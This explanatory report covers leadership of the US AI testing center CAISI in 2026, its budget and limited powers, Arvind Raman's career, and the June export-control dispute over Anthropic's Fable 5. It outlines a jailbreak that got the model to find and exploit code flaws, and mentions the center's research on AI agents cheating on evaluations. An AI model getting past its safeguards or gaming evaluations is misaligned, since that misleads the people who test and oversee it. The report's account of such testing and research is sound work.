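# Arvind Raman as acting head of the US government's AI testing center, July to December 2026

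## The federal center that tests AI models

Chris Fall resigned on 20 July 2026 after three months as director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government office that tests the most capable AI models. Arvind Raman, the head of the center's parent institute, became acting director, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The center still had no permanent director on 8 November 2026, the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026).

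The center began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, became CAISI in June 2025, and has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) since autumn 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI of any kind. Under all three names, the center's staff have examined frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, for abilities that could do serious harm.

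### A measurement institute in the Commerce Department

The parent institute is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a science agency of the US Commerce Department. It started in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards, a federal physical science laboratory, and took its present name in 1988. Its main campus is in Gaithersburg, Maryland, outside Washington. The House Science Committee (2026) gives its mission as promoting American innovation and industrial competitiveness, and NIST pursues this largely by working out how to measure things well. In NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, the biggest laboratory program is metrology, the science of measurement, with $332 million in fiscal 2026, compared with $56 million for AI.

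NIST's director is also an under secretary of commerce, so authority over the center runs from the commerce secretary through that director to whoever leads the center. The center's place below the director is less clear. The budget submission contains two organization charts, one of them reflecting a reorganization that Congress heard about in April 2026. Both show six laboratories and several offices, but not the center. In slides for its outside advisory committee, NIST (2026) placed the center beside the Information Technology Laboratory, which works on AI trustworthiness and technical standards more broadly. The center has been part of NIST from the start, so ABC News overstates its separation by calling it an independent division of the Commerce Department.

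The government gave AI testing to NIST, a measurement institute, partly because of precedent. Frazier (2025) notes in *A Self-Imposed AI Brain Drain* that Trump charged NIST with creating technical standards for AI in 2019. The choice also has a good scientific basis, because a test score for an AI model is a measurement, and a bad measurement misleads. The center's researchers have published work on AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own) that cheat on standardized evaluations to score higher. They have also found that security benchmarks often overstate how well a model withstands an attacker who adapts.

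Frazier also points out that NIST makes recommendations and carries out the technical side of policies that others in the administration set, but does not decide the country's AI policy. Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, liked this arrangement. At his confirmation hearing in early 2025, he praised NIST's scientists and said he wanted a "light-touch model" for AI like the one in cybersecurity, where NIST writes voluntary standards. Meyer (2025), in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency*, reported those remarks three weeks later, when the institute looked close to losing most of its staff.

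### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

President Biden signed an executive order on AI in late October 2023. The same week, the Department of Commerce (2023) announced that NIST would set up a US AI Safety Institute to carry out the department's part of the order. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, was in Britain for an international AI safety summit, where the British government was launching a similar body. The American institute was to help develop standards for the safety, security and testing of models, write standards for authenticating AI-generated content, and give researchers places to test for new risks. It was to draw on universities, companies and civil society, and to align its work with institutes in allied countries.

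Raimondo named Elizabeth Kelly its first director in February 2024. Kelly, a lawyer who had also worked in financial technology, had been special assistant to the president for economic policy at the White House. Her NIST biography (2024) calls her "a driving force" behind the domestic parts of Biden's executive order. Others led the technical work. Elham Tabassi, NIST's chief AI adviser, became chief technology officer, and later that year Raimondo made Paul Christiano head of AI safety (Department of Commerce, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*). Christiano had earlier led work at OpenAI on alignment, the problem of making models do what people intend, and he still held his government post in July 2026. During Kelly's year as director, the institute opened an office in the San Francisco area and reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic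 to test their models before release.

Trump rescinded Biden's order soon after returning to office in January 2025. The institute remained, but the decision left its purpose in doubt, and Kelly left on 5 February, as Dastin reported for Reuters. NIST also had no permanent head. Its director, Laurie Locascio, had left at the start of the year. Axios (2025) reported that Craig Burkhardt was acting director, that there was no nominee for the permanent post, and that the law limited his acting service to 210 days.

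Two weeks after Kelly's exit came reports that the administration would dismiss about 500 NIST employees, out of roughly 3,400, who were still on probation. Probation typically lasts a year in US agencies, and the institute was so new that most of its people were still serving it. Meyer thought the plan might prove fatal. It did not. On 3 June 2025 Lutnick announced that the institute would continue inside NIST under a new name and with a new list of tasks. In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), the center's staff were to

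- write guidelines for AI security with the rest of NIST, and help industry develop voluntary standards;
- make voluntary agreements with AI developers, and lead unclassified tests of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons";
- assess what American and adversary systems can do, how widely foreign systems have spread, and where the international competition stands;
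- look for security flaws and covert foreign influence in adversaries' systems, including backdoors, which are hidden ways to control or enter a system;
- coordinate testing with the defense, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies;
- represent American interests abroad against regulation that the administration considers burdensome, and work for US dominance of international AI standards.

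Studying adversaries' models and resisting foreign regulation were new tasks for the center. The word "safety" was dropped from its name. Its list of tasks no longer included standards for authenticating AI-generated content, the promise to align work with allied institutes, or any mention of civil society. Lutnick described the center as industry's main point of contact in the government and said that people had for too long used national security as a cover for "censorship and regulations".

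Some of the work dropped from the list continued. In March 2026 the center still considered the UK's institute one of its partners for sharing test results, and the Information Technology Laboratory was evaluating methods for dealing with deepfakes.

Observers disagreed about how much the center had changed. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, saw the same core mission under a new name. Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece for Harvard's Kennedy School, saw a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability and toward innovation, speed and competitiveness. MacKenzie is right about the daily work, since the testing of American frontier models and the agreements behind it survived. But Carvao describes the center's purpose better, because a focus on "demonstrable" risks favors harms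 that a tester can show today, such as help with a cyberattack, over slower or more speculative ones.

It is unclear who ran the center after Kelly left. Meyer wrote in February 2025 that it had no permanent leader. When NIST briefed its advisory committee on 27 March 2026, the center's chief of staff, Andrew Kane, presented for it, and the slides named no director. The post was probably empty until April 2026, with Kane and other senior staff keeping the work going. That month the administration filled it, very briefly with the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns and then with Fall.

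### Staff and money

ABC News put the center's allocation at $10 million a year, which roughly matches the budget documents. For fiscal 2026, which ran from October 2025 to September 2026, Congress directed at least $55 million to NIST's AI research, of which the center could receive "up to" $10 million, according to the text that Federal Budget IQ quotes. NIST's own submission uses a base of $11 million.

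The center also had money from outside its annual appropriation. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, counts a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for agencies' technology projects, spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026. Adding half of the loan to the appropriation gives about $15 million for fiscal 2026. The Associated Press figure is therefore correct for what Congress provided but a third below what the center could spend that year. The two years of the loan had ended by November 2026, so the lower figure may again have been the better measure of the center's budget.

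The same difference explains two comparisons with Britain that seem to conflict. ABC News says the center gets about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July 2026 article in the AI policy publication Transformer, says the British institute has almost six times the center's funding and more than three times its staff. Eight times $10 million is $80 million, and almost six times $15 million is a little under $90 million, so the two accounts roughly agree about the British budget but compare it with different American figures. IFP says that if the United States spent the same share of its total budget on AI evaluation as Britain does, the center would have $850 million a year.

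For fiscal 2027 the administration asked Congress for $27 million for the center. The same budget would cut NIST's funding from $1.85 billion to $854 million, and the center's increase was the only program increase in it. Much of the overall cut came from dropping one-time projects that members of Congress had added the year before. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gives $28 million for the center, probably because it counts from the 2026 budget as Congress passed it, while the administration's request starts from an inflation-adjusted figure.

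IFP estimates that a limited center, able to run basic evaluations and write baseline standards, would cost about $26 million. It estimates that doing everything the White House assigned to the center in its July 2025 AI Action Plan would cost $84 million. IFP advocates for a larger center, but it based these estimates on itemized costs for staff and computing and on comparisons with similar bodies abroad.

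NIST's budget lists 93 positions for all of its AI work in fiscal 2026 but does not separate out the center's share. The increase would add 34 positions at the center, including five AI research scientists, five evaluation scientists and two senior specialists in offensive cyber operations, on salaries of about $144,000 to $169,000. NIST's careers page describes small teams in Washington and San Francisco that include software engineers, AI researchers, measurement scientists and experts in cyber and biological security.

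### No power to stop a release

The center tests models and advises on them, but it cannot block a release. Developers submit models under voluntary agreements, and if a test finds a problem, the most that NIST (2026) expects from the latest agreements is "voluntary product improvements". Transformer reports that nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies is legally required to heed the center's findings. Congress has not written the center's responsibilities into law, which is why Lutnick could rewrite them with an announcement.

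The government as a whole has more power over AI models than the center does. In 2026 the Commerce Department, which houses the center, used export controls to restrict two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and the administration delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. The center has no formal part in such decisions, and Transformer found that it had only a marginal role in these. Its staff appear to have tested the Anthropic model days before it went offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. The outcome depended on a contest among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, and the center's evaluations seem to have had little influence.

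Lack of legal power does not fully explain this. The British institute also has no direct regulatory powers, yet Transformer credits it with more influence across its government. In their documentation for these same models, OpenAI and Anthropic listed several vulnerabilities found by British testers and none found by the American center. The AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill that a House committee took up in late June 2026, would write the center's duties into law and raise its funding to $20 million. Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow at the Institute for Law and AI, told Transformer that the center could then do much what it does now, "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more".

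## Two directors in three months, April to July 2026

The Commerce Department's first choice to run the center was Collin Burns, an AI researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. His LinkedIn profile lists his start at Anthropic as December 2024, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*. He would have brought recent experience inside two of the companies whose models the center tests.

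The administration was in open conflict with one of them, Anthropic. The Pentagon wanted a contract that let it use the company's models for "any lawful purpose", while Anthropic wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that when the talks failed, the administration told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. It also labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which no administration had ever done to an American business. Anthropic challenged the label in court.

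### The removal of Collin Burns

News of the change at the center broke on 23 April 2026. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported for the Daily Signal, a conservative news site, that Burns was still going through onboarding when the department picked Chris Fall instead. Mitchell relied on unnamed sources and on a Commerce official, who thanked Burns for being willing to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction, but gave no reason. The Daily Signal later corrected the story because an earlier version said Burns was leaving the center, which implied that he had already arrived.

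The Washington Post gave a harsher account on 24 April, reporting that the White House pushed Burns out after four days over ties to Anthropic. According to MeriTalk's summary of the Post story, Burns was told to resign after the White House realized where he had worked. Later accounts are closer to the Post's than to the Daily Signal's. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* says Burns left less than a week after taking office. The Associated Press story that ABC News carried in November describes a director "hired and then fired within days", without naming Burns or giving a source. Neither adds much support to the Post's account, because both could be repeating it.

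The accounts of whether Burns ever held the job conflict less than they seem to. New federal employees spend their first days on onboarding, so Burns could have been in the post while still being processed into it. The accounts disagree more about who made the decision and why. The Commerce official presented it as the department's own choice and gave no motive. The Post reported that the White House made the decision and that Anthropic was the reason. That motive fits the state of the White House's relations with Anthropic that spring, and the official did not deny it.

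One detail in the Post's version is hard to take literally. Burns's employer was on a public profile, and it is difficult to believe that the people recruiting an AI researcher did not know it. More likely, Commerce knew and did not mind, but somebody at the White House found out late and objected. The administration was inconsistent about Anthropic in any case. In the same week, as Mitchell noted, there were reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, was using the company's newest model.

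### Chris Fall

Fall, by contrast, had trained as a mechanical engineer, earned a doctorate in neuroscience at the University of Virginia and a business degree at Northwestern, and worked as an academic in neurobiology and bioengineering, according to *Chris Fall, Ph.D*, a biography from ORAU, a consortium of research universities. He spent the rest of his career managing government science. Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, dates his first posts at the Office of Naval Research, which funds science for the US Navy, to 2012. He ran its international liaison office and then became deputy director of research. He then spent three years at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy under two administrations, first working on defense programs and then serving as acting lead for national security and international affairs. He returned to the Navy in 2017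 as acting chief scientist.

In 2018 Fall moved to the Energy Department. He was acting director of ARPA-E, its agency for early-stage energy technology, and then director of the Office of Science, a post that requires Senate confirmation. That office is the country's largest funder of basic research in the physical sciences and oversees 10 of the department's 17 national laboratories. After the first Trump administration he joined MITRE, a nonprofit that does technical research for the government, as vice president for applied sciences. MITRE's page *Chris Fall* describes a group of more than 1,100 people working on subjects such as quantum computing, synthetic biology and space. By the time Commerce chose him for the center, he was advising the department's deputy secretary.

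The department replaced a specialist in AI models with a science administrator it already employed. Fall had no obvious record in evaluating AI models, but he knew the defense and energy agencies the center coordinates its tests with, and he had run organizations far larger than the center. A Commerce spokesman told Mitchell that Fall would be the center's "next Director" and praised his "scientific leadership". NIST confirmed the appointment about a week later. Neither statement, as reported, described the job as temporary. When Fall resigned in July, a Commerce official told Axios that the department had always intended the job to be temporary.

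Under Fall, the center signed new testing agreements with developers in May. By July it had also published assessments of two Chinese models with freely downloadable weights, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, though NDTV notes that it revealed little about how it evaluates models. But its position in the government was weakening. An executive order that Trump signed on 2 June divided the testing of new models among several security agencies and did not give the center the main role, according to *AISN #75*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, an advocacy group. By 26 June, Senator Budd, a Republican, was asking the White House about reports that the center had been ordered to stop publishing its findings (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026).

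### How the June dispute began

The largest event of Fall's three months was a fight between his department and Anthropic. It stemmed from Mythos, a model Anthropic released in April that can find unknown security flaws in software and chain them into working attacks. Anthropic considered the model too dangerous for general release. It gave a group of American technology and financial firms access through a program called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their systems before attackers got similar tools.

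The program grew quickly. Herrera and Nolan describe 12 launch partners, then about 40 more American companies, then an administration-approved list of 111 trusted organizations, many of them abroad. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 others. The Washington Post reported that one of these was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of having ties to China. Some news accounts identified it as SK Telecom, which denied any such ties. The administration then threatened Anthropic with export controls, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). A source close to Anthropic said the company had cut off the customer without needing a threat. The Post also reported that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before the next model came out.

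That model came out on Tuesday 9 June, in two versions. Mythos 5 went to a small number of Glasswing partners with some of its safeguards removed. Fable 5, the same underlying model with strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks, went to the public. Anthropic had outsiders spend weeks before the release trying to break those safeguards. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) lists the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute among the testers. The company also said that the government had explicitly approved the release. Nobody has publicly identified the official or agency that gave the approval, so it is unclear whether the center did.

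### From a phone call to a shutdown

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way around Fable's safeguards within days and told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about another matter. They encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos because AI-assisted attacks posed a danger to banks. Jassy did so the same day. According to Herrera and Nolan, he also stressed that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every leading model, including those of other companies.

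The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown*, citing Axios, reports that at least five companies besides Amazon contacted senior officials between Thursday evening and Friday morning. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, then called a meeting of top White House officials.

The two sides describe Friday 12 June differently. The administration says officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily, and that the company refused to treat the problem as real. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company never refused to resolve the issue. Another told Herrera and Nolan that the demand to fix the flaw or pull the models came without any earlier sign that the government saw a national security threat. Both sides describe a 90-minute deadline but disagree on whether officials set it before the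 formal order or along with it.

The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time in a letter from Commerce Secretary Lutnick. It required Anthropic to get a government license before making Fable 5 or Mythos 5 available to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the United States, including the company's own employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone by 10 p.m. The NSA, which had been using Mythos, was among the users affected, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026).

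### The stated reason and the law behind it

Freifeld and Shepardson, who saw a copy of Lutnick's letter for Reuters, report in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* that he justified the order by the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get hold of the models. Anthropic complained that the letter contained no specifics, and it understood from conversations that the real trigger was the jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. The administration's public case was also based on that jailbreak. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* describes it as opening up the full cyber abilities of the more powerful model. The two reasons are compatible, since a foreign intelligence service could use a public model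 with breakable safeguards. But a company given only the letter's reason would not know what it must fix.

Commerce acted through an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a license for particular exports. The department sends these fairly regularly to American semiconductor firms about specific customers, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains. It had never used one to cut off every foreign national from a product that had not previously been under export controls.

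Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by a law firm that advises companies on such rules, identifies two grounds in the letter. They are a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation about goods that might reach military intelligence users in certain countries. Neither fits the order well. The regulation names particular countries, while the order applied to citizens of every country. Users of Fable also never receive the model; they send it text over the internet and get text back. Commerce had advised exporters in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software of this kind is not an export, and a bill to extend its authority to remote access was still pending in Congress.

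Mayer Brown does accept that the worry about foreign military intelligence had a factual basis, given what the models could reportedly do. The legal researcher Charlie Bullock was blunter, telling Herrera and Nolan that the order stood on "very shaky legal ground". An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn it. Commerce had also acted without a formal interagency review. S&P Global (2026) reported on 17 July that Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, whose bureau administers export controls, had confirmed this to a House committee and argued that the law did not require such a review.

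### Was the jailbreak dangerous?

Anthropic did not think so. It said the Amazon technique amounted to asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Fable found a number of vulnerabilities this way and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when the company gave other models the same tasks, several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could reproduce the exploit, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5.

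This argument is strong if the tests were fair, because a safeguard failure releases nothing dangerous if any cheap model will do the same thing. Anthropic ran the tests itself, but its position had some outside support. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who reviewed the Amazon report at the company's request, told reporters that it described a way of prompting that defenders use, and called the government's response wildly disproportionate. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions.

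Officials were not persuaded, and their objection went beyond this particular jailbreak. Anthropic had described Mythos as too dangerous for the public, then released the same model to the public with safeguards it admitted were imperfect. An administration official complained to Axios that the company knew a jailbreak could happen and distributed the model anyway. Anthropic replied that no developer can make a model impossible to jailbreak. It aimed to keep jailbreaks narrow or very hard to find, and to catch the rest by monitoring. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities at once. On the public evidence, Anthropic was right about the Amazon finding, and officials were right that the government had no agreed way to decide how much remaining risk was acceptable.

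Some suspected that the order was motivated by hostility to Anthropic. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, pointed out to CyberScoop that the same administration had repeatedly been willing to weaken export controls elsewhere. A source familiar with the government's thinking added to that suspicion by telling Axios that the solution might be an "attitude fix" at Anthropic. Still, the first alarm came from a company that had at least $13 billion invested in Anthropic and no interest in hurting it. Bad relations probably explain the order's speed and bluntness better than they explain the concern behind it.

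### Eighteen days

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday 14 June and met officials at the Commerce Department on Monday, with Cairncross taking part. Lutnick held regular calls with the company. The talks ended on Tuesday without a result. On Wednesday Trump and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sat in the same room at the G7 summit in France. By Thursday Politico was reporting work on a deal that included a shared method for judging how serious a jailbreak is.

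Lutnick first eased the license requirement for Mythos 5 on Friday 26 June, in a second letter that exempted a group of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Nextgov puts the group at around 100 organizations. The controls on Fable 5 stayed in place. OpenAI had meanwhile agreed, at the government's request, to release GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners. This suggests that officials' concern had spread beyond Anthropic, although Anthropic had received an order rather than a request.

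Commerce lifted the remaining controls on Tuesday 30 June, eighteen days after imposing them, and Anthropic restored access to Fable the next day. According to NDTV, Lutnick said Commerce lifted the controls because the company had addressed the government's safety concerns. Working with the government, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that watches conversations and blocks requests that look harmful. It stops the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases and passes blocked requests to an older, weaker model, but it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. If Anthropic's own analysis of the jailbreak is correct, its customers got a slightly worse product with very little extra security, and the company accepted that to get its model back on sale.

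### What the center did

The center's known contribution was technical testing. Anthropic wrote on 30 June that CAISI researchers had tested both the earlier safeguards and the new ones and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The only source for this verdict is Anthropic, which was relaunching a product. But misquoting the Commerce Department's testers on the day Commerce lifted the controls would have been reckless, so the statement is probably accurate, though perhaps incomplete.

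It leaves out when the researchers tested the earlier safeguards. Transformer reported that the center's staff appear to have tested the model days before it went offline, which suggests they did so before the order. In that case, Lutnick banned a model whose safeguards his department's specialists had examined and probably rated highly. If the researchers tested the old safeguards only afterwards, as a baseline for the new ones, the center's work may have helped end the dispute, but it played no part in the decision to ban the model.

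Fall does not have much of a role in either possibility. Herrera and Nolan's reconstruction of the first week describes roles for Bessent, Lutnick and the presidential adviser David Sacks, but does not mention Fall or the center. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026), published during the dispute, describes Cairncross holding his own technical meetings and clashing with Bessent.

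The settlement did not secure the center's place in later cases either. Anthropic promised "designated government partners" earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside the evaluators, and computing power for their tests. It did not say which agencies these partners would be. In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a program to coordinate across federal agencies the reports of software vulnerabilities found with AI. The named participants included Commerce and Homeland Security but not the center.

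## Arvind Raman's career up to his swearing-in at NIST, June 2026

Arvind Raman is a mechanical engineer who spent 25 years on the faculty of Purdue University in Indiana before he joined the government. He grew up in India, where his family moved often because of his father's civil service job and his mother taught chemistry, according to Purdue Engineering's *'Once-in-a-generation opportunity'*. He earned a bachelor's degree in mechanical engineering at the Indian Institute of Technology in Delhi in 1991 and went to Purdue for a master's, arriving with $600 and one suitcase. He then earned a doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley, and held a short research post in Darmstadt, Germany.

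Purdue hired Raman as an assistant professor in 2000 and gave him a named chair in 2012. In *Statement of Arvind Raman*, he told senators that he spent a month doing research at NIST soon after joining the faculty, and that this led to many later collaborations (Raman, 2026). NIST (2026) says the joint work was in nanotechnology.

### Research on measuring very small things

Raman's field is nonlinear dynamics, the study of moving systems that do not respond in proportion to the force on them. Purdue University's *Arvind Raman selected as the next dean of Purdue's College of Engineering* lists three areas where he applied it: atomic force microscopy, human biomechanics, and the manufacture of flexible electronics on continuous rolls.

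An atomic force microscope touches a sample with a fine tip at the end of a tiny flexible beam. When the tip presses on the surface, the beam bends, and a laser reflected off the beam shows how far. The beam acts as a spring, so multiplying how far it bends by its stiffness gives the force. Moving the tip back and forth across the sample produces a map of its surface, and pressing the tip in shows how soft the sample is.

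The microscope measures force and depth, but a biologist who wants to know how stiff a cell is needs a formula that connects them. The classic one, for a round tip pressing into a soft elastic material, is

F = 4/3 × E/(1 − ν²) × √R × d^1.5

Here F is the force, E the stiffness of the material, R the radius of the tip, d the depth, and ν a measure of how much the material bulges sideways when squeezed. For a cell with a stiffness of 1,000 pascals and a ν of 0.5, pressing a tip with a radius of 5 micrometers half a micrometer deep takes about 1.4 billionths of a newton. That force bends a typical soft beam (0.1 newtons per meter) by 14 nanometers. Pressing twice as deep takes about 4.0 billionths of a newton, or 2.8 times the force. Someone who assumed that force rises in proportion to depth would expect only 2.8 billionths and wrongly conclude that the cell is 40% stiffer further down.

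Real cells are harder to measure than this because they flow as well as spring back. ProPublica's *Arvind Raman*, which reproduces his financial disclosure, lists a copyright on source code for calculating both properties of a cell from the microscope's record of force and distance. It also lists two patents on ways to measure tension in a sheet of material running between rollers.

In many of these microscopes, the tip vibrates and touches the sample only briefly in each cycle. The forces near a surface change steeply over less than a nanometer, so the tip can vibrate in either of two ways under the same settings. A jump from one to the other can look like a feature of the sample. The Department of Commerce's *Arvind Raman* credits him with helping scientists and industry recognize nonlinear effects and use them to measure faster and better. That praise comes from his employer, but the American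 Society of Mechanical Engineers also gave him an award for research on nonlinear mechanics down to the nanoscale. Purdue University reports that thousands of researchers use his simulation tools for the microscope.

### Dean of engineering at Purdue

Raman, who calls himself an "accidental administrator", moved into management in 2014 as Purdue's first associate dean for global engineering programs, and later held two more senior posts. From 2018 to 2023 he also led a research program on practical problems in poorer countries. The US Agency for International Development (USAID) funded it with up to $70 million, the largest award in the engineering college's history.

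He became dean of the college in April 2023. Purdue Engineering's *Facts and Figures* lists 494 faculty members and, in fall 2024, 13,688 undergraduates and 5,617 graduate students. Bachelor's degrees rose from 2,414 in 2023–24 to 3,100 in 2024–25, and Purdue now awards more engineering degrees a year than any other American university. Raman deserves only part of the credit, since most of the 2025 graduates would have enrolled before he became dean, though he already oversaw undergraduate education as executive associate dean.

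Purdue as a whole spent just over $1 billion on research in fiscal 2025, according to the university's *Purdue surpasses $1B in total research expenditures for the first time*. That was almost 40% more than three years earlier. The College of Engineering accounted for some of this, and its research spending reached a record under Raman.

Purdue's largest semiconductor and AI programs extended beyond Raman's college. Purdue University's *Purdue announces 3-pronged Purdue Computes initiative* describes a university-wide plan from April 2023, two weeks after he became dean. The plan included $100 million of semiconductor facilities and an Institute of Physical AI, which was to apply AI to problems such as drug manufacturing and transportation. Mark Lundstrom, the interim dean before Raman, stayed in charge of semiconductor work across the university.

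Raman's own contribution was Vision 2030, a strategy for the college. Purdue Engineering's *Vision 2030 Presentation* lists semiconductors and "Autonomy & AI" among six fields of opportunity. When he took the job, he said he wanted research centers to examine how AI could raise productivity rather than do harm. He promoted AI as a subject for others to research, alongside space and cancer therapy.

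From October 2024 he sat on the board of governors of the Global Trusted Tech Standard, a project of the Krach Institute for Tech Diplomacy. This was his one outside role close to NIST's work.

### From nomination to oath

The top job at NIST became vacant in January 2025, when Laurie Locascio left to run the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), according to ExecutiveGov's *Arvind Raman Nominated as Commerce Under Secretary for Standards & Technology*. ANSI is a private organization that coordinates voluntary standards in the United States. Craig Burkhardt, who became NIST's deputy director that month, served as acting director for well over a year.

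Congress received Raman's nomination on 2 October 2025. At a press conference in February 2025, Trump had cited Raman's USAID program as an example of wasteful spending, according to McKenzie (2025), in *Trump Nominates Engineer Arvind Raman as Next NIST Director*. Trump's quoted remarks mention Purdue but not Raman. The administration later terminated the program.

It may have affected how Raman presented himself. He gave the Senate Commerce Committee a 35-page résumé on 25 February 2026 and replaced it the next day with a 30-page version. In the committee's *Democratic Questions for the Record* (2026), senior Democrat Maria Cantwell listed some of the cuts, which included passages on coordinating diversity initiatives, recruiting women and minorities, and helping USAID missions design aid programs. Raman replied that the final version highlighted his most impactful accomplishments and that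 nobody had told or advised him to change it. He did not explain why the cuts Cantwell listed fell on subjects the administration was campaigning against.

The Senate had returned the first nomination to the White House on 3 January 2026, under a standing rule on unfinished nominations, so Trump had to submit it again. The committee held its hearing on 5 March and approved Raman 16 to 12 a week later. Manufacturing Dive (2026) reports that every Republican on the committee voted for him and most Democrats voted against him.

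The full Senate confirmed him on 18 May by 46 votes to 43. The U.S. Senate's *Vote Summary* (2026) shows that this was a single vote on 49 nominees, including ambassadors, federal prosecutors and the director of the Bureau of Land Management. No Democrat voted yes. Because the vote covered so many people, it is very weak evidence of what senators thought of Raman, and the committee vote is better evidence.

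Lutnick swore Raman in on 30 June 2026 as the 18th director of NIST and the fifth under secretary of commerce for standards and technology. On the same day, the Commerce Department lifted its remaining export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5. Raman may have started work earlier in the month. Purdue University's *Raman confirmed as U.S. undersecretary of commerce for standards and technology* (2026) gives 1 June as the date his appointment took effect, and Boeckl (2026), in *NIST Organizational Updates*, already listed him as director on 16 June. The NIST post was his first job in the federal government, according to ANSI's *Senate Confirms Arvind Raman as NIST Director* (2026). His disclosure describes an unpaid leave from Purdue's faculty.

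### What Raman told senators about AI

Raman talked most readily about standards. He argued that if the United States leads in setting them, international commerce will rest on American values such as free markets, privacy and freedom of speech. Otherwise, he said, other countries will fill the gap with "state-based ideas". Nextgov's *NIST director nominee commits to support AI standards-setting, manufacturing* (2026) notes that NIST officials under Biden had also pushed for American leadership in AI standards. Raman told Cantwell that he would "proudly play" the part of bringing industry and government together on a common standard for AI.

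Ted Cruz, the committee's Republican chairman, thought NIST had strayed from objective science under Biden when it issued the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organizations that build or use AI. He asked Raman to commit to returning NIST to an "apolitical mission" and to keeping it from promoting left-wing ideology "under the guise of 'safety'". Nextgov attributes the quoted words to Raman. *Senators Grill NIST Director Nominee* (Zhang, 2026), which gives a fuller account, attributes them to Cruz and reports that Raman agreed to them.

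It is unclear what Raman thought he was giving up. In his written answers, he twice cited a re-released version of the same framework as a key example of the work NIST should do. The AI Action Plan calls for that new version, so both positions followed administration policy.

He was clearer about testing. In a written answer to Senator Amy Klobuchar, he said the center and the Information Technology Laboratory should continue to test and evaluate models, and should do basic research on how to measure AI. He wrote that NIST's focus should be "the very best measurement science in the world for advanced AI systems". Senator John Hickenlooper asked how he would empower the center and balance its work with the laboratory's. Raman said he would prioritize evaluations of American and adversary systems and guidelines for making AI secure and trustworthy, but he did not say how he would balance the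 two groups' work.

Senator Ben Ray Luján asked the best technical question: how would Raman, as an engineer, develop an evaluation framework that defines the conditions under which an AI system can be expected to work reliably? Raman had spent years on the limits of a measuring instrument and should have been able to say something about that, but he sent back nearly the same paragraph he had sent Klobuchar. Nominees usually prepare written answers with help from the department they hope to join, so these answers are a better guide to the administration's position than to Raman's own thinking.

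On several matters he declined to commit himself:

- Cantwell noted that the center had no permanent director and asked whether he would make sure it got one. He answered that it was "premature to discuss specific personnel actions" before he had conferred with the department and Lutnick.
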